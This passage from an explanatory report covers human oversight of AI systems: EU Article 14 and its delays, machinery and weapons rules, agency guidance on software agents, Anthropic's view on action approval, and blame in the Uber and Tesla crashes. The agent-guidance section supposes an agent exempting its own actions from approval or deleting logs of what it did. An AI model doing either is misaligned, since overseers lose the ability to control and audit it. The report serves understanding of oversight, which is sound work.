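| What the AI or algorithm decides | Settings of two valves | Which task to try, and sometimes how to move | Insulin flow and extra doses | Each movement in clipping and cutting |
| What it cannot do | Exceed fixed rules or disable the interlocks | Exceed the force limit | Give an extra dose above 6 units or more than once an hour | Work outside one phase of the operation |
| Who supervises | Control-room operators | One person for three to five robots | The person wearing it | A surgeon or researcher |
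| What overrides it | Operators, interlocks and emergency shutdown | Off switch and automatic force stop | The user | Spoken corrections or a manual takeover |
| Fallback | Normal control system, with manual valve settings | Robot stops | Fixed dose schedule | A person continues the operation |
| Reported result | 40% less steam; over four years without a model-related problem | About 77,000 trials, most of them unsuccessful | 11 percentage points more time in the healthy range | Eight of eight procedures completed on dead pig tissue |

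## Legal duties and responsibility for failures

Legislators have begun to require some of the measures that plant operators and robot makers adopted voluntarily, and courts have begun to decide who is responsible when supervision fails. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but most do not apply yet.

### What Article 14 requires

Most of the safety duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or protecting the supply of water, gas and electricity, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device.

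Article 14 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This table paraphrases the five abilities a supervisor must have, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, with examples from the fictional water plant.

| What the supervisor must be able to do | Example at the water plant |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The operator knows which river conditions the training data left out, and has a second chlorine sensor |
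| Stay aware of automation bias | Training, with dangerous test proposals from time to time |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows which readings led to the proposed dose |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The operator can set the dose by hand without asking permission |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The stop button switches to a simple backup controller and keeps the chlorine flowing |

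Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a model that sets doses alone overnight would need stronger measures than one that only suggests doses. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve actions in advance, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

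Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. The provider must make it possible for supervisors to stay aware of the bias. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the deployer also controls the workload, and an operator who has to approve 96 proposals a day may stop reading them despite being well aware of automation bias.

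Article 14 also sets no maximum miss rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that oversight is supposed to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity, have been met. The remaining errors are likely to be the hard ones. An inspector can easily confirm that a plant has a stop button and a training course, but that may prove little, since the trained doctors still followed faulty AI advice. Measuring how many test faults the operators catch would give much better evidence.

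### Which systems must comply, and when

The fictional plant's model is high-risk only if it counts as a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that the term covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger either. A system meant solely to improve performance or efficiency does not have a safety purpose.

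A model that controls the disinfection of drinking water would probably qualify as a safety component, since a wrong dose can make people ill. A lawyer could dispute this, because an explanatory note in the original Act describes safety components as parts the infrastructure can function without. A model that only reduces the pumps' electricity use would probably not qualify, unless its failure could endanger someone.

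The Omnibus also postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Many systems will not have to comply even then. A provider that puts a design on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it makes no significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could therefore buy a dosing model in November 2027 and run it for years without having to meet Article 14. This exemption may discourage the provider from redesigning an old model, even to make it safer.

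### AI in machinery

Robots and other machines come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. The AI Act would originally have applied to their AI safety components too. The Omnibus removed most of this overlap, so the Act's Article 14 no longer applies to those components directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, explains that a manufacturer should then not need a separate assessment under each law.

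An article in Social Europe objects that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical guards and human judgement, so a failure can kill workers. Moving the rules does not in itself delay protection, since the AI Act's requirements for products start on the same date. But workers' protection from machines will then depend on how much of Article 14's already settled wording the Commission carries over.

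According to the European Parliament, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is less clear whether this phrase covers a model that stops learning before installation.

The European Union allows the remote supervisor of a machine that moves around by itself only to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see, directly or indirectly, where it is working. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. It must also work inside a protected enclosure, carry sensors that detect people and obstacles, or both.

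A supervisor could therefore stop the warehouse robot before it reached the pallet, but could not order it to ignore its obstacle sensor. The regulation defines this supervision as "non permanent", so the machine has to be safe when nobody is watching. People are bad at watching for rare failures, so this requirement is a more realistic basis for safety than constant attention.

### Voluntary guidance on software agents

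Many software agents will never count as high-risk under the AI Act. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, together with two from the United States, published advice on such agents in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and giving each agent the least access it needs. They also advise organisations to expand an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and to reduce them after failures.

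The agencies want a person to approve an action beforehand if an error would have serious consequences, as when an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. The designer or operator should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decided this could exempt its own actions. An agent's request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it, since the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did. Until standards mature, ASD and its partners advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

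This guidance is voluntary, but it could still matter in a lawsuit, because a court might treat official advice as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. By contrast, the Australian Government's technical standard requires its agencies to make a person accountable for an AI agent's decisions and to keep a person in or on the loop.

### Human judgment in autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems that are exclusively for military use. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

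Under the directive, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to use a weapon and against what kind of target, and no one has to approve each target. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt.

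The Pentagon's standard leaves far more to interpretation than Article 14, which lists what a supervisor must be able to do. The Pentagon's standard also concerns weapons, so it appears not to cover targeting software that only makes recommendations, as Maven did before the Minab strike.

### The dispute over mandatory approval

Supporters of mandatory approval want a person to approve each consequential action before an AI system takes it. Their best argument is that some harm cannot be undone. If an agent deletes the only copy of a record, stopping the agent afterwards will not recover the record.

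Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it was too early to mandate particular forms of supervision. It wrote that making people approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thought rules should focus on whether people can monitor a system effectively and intervene.

Anthropic based this partly on how customers use its models. People were involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The drop could still be a concern, because people may be least involved in the work where errors are hardest to spot. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These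 figures show that the agent needed less help, but they don't show whether fewer dangerous errors got through.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and it acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise. The experiment in which testers approved 86% of dangerous commands is better evidence for Anthropic's position because it directly measured how often people missed dangers.

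Anthropic and the six security agencies disagree less than they seem to, since Anthropic objects to approving every action and the agencies want approval only for actions with serious consequences. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample of about a million were irreversible, so an agent that needed approval only for those would stop about 8 times in 1,000 actions. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the actions and could not always tell real ones from simulations. Some reversible actions also do serious harm before anyone reverses them.

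European law is mostly consistent with Anthropic's position. Except for biometric identification, Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to override and stop a system, not that they approve each action in advance. But it also requires oversight to be effective. If an action is irreversible and takes effect immediately, a supervisor can override it only beforehand, so a court could conclude that such an action requires prior approval. This is an interpretation that courts cannot settle until the rules apply.

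The power to intervene is not enough either. Uber's operator in Tempe could brake and steer, but she was not watching the road. A good rule would therefore require evidence that supervisors catch errors in time, whether they approve actions or monitor them.

### The moral crumple zone

If the law gives someone the job of stopping an AI system, that person is an obvious target for blame when it causes harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

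One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The unlit light meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Accounts that blamed the operators left out how much the panel had misled them.

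The same injustice could occur at the water plant if one drifting sensor gave false readings to both the model and the operator. The log would show who approved the dangerous dose, but not that the plant's managers had refused to pay for a second sensor. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create an illusion of human control.

### The Uber and Tesla cases

After the crash in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with relatives of the woman who died.

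The operator only partly fits Elish's description, because she would have had some control over the outcome if she had been watching the road. But only she was convicted of a crime, even though Uber had removed other protections, which made it much more likely that one person's inattention would kill someone.

A civil jury divided the blame differently in a case against Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault.

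In August 2025, the jury found the driver, McGee, mostly to blame but held Tesla partly responsible because of faulty technology (Fortune, 2025). It put Tesla's share of the responsibility at 33% (CBT News). Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

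Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, the Chamber led a coalition of business groups that asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

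The two cases do not show that courts have changed their minds about who is responsible, because Arizona prosecutors had to consider whether they could prove a crime, while a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage. The Florida verdict is one jury's decision, and the appeals court may reverse it, but for now it shows that a company can be held liable even when a human was supposed to be supervising.

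### Why responsibility still needs a name

Plant operators who are never held responsible might be careless. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability in a flight simulator. Participants who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than those who did not. Accountability can therefore make people check more carefully, but it cannot help them see an error that does not show on any of their instruments.

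The same argument applies to companies. A manufacturer has more reason to install a better driver-monitoring camera if it expects to pay part of the damages than if it can blame the driver. Tesla argued in its challenge to the verdict that such liability would "chill innovation" and "harm road safety". That could happen if juries punished companies for technology that prevents more crashes than it causes. But a company without any liability would have less reason to find out whether its technology prevents more crashes than it causes.

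Responsibility works best when it falls on whoever could have prevented the failure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of individual outputs from oversight of the whole system's performance and of compliance with the law, and different people can do each job. At the water plant, the operator could be responsible for doing the hourly hand tests, and an engineer for noticing the rise in the weekly error count. The manager would be responsible for staffing and for any decision to do without a second sensor. If the model and the operator then both made a mistake because the first sensor was wrong, investigators would have reason to question the manager as well as the operator.
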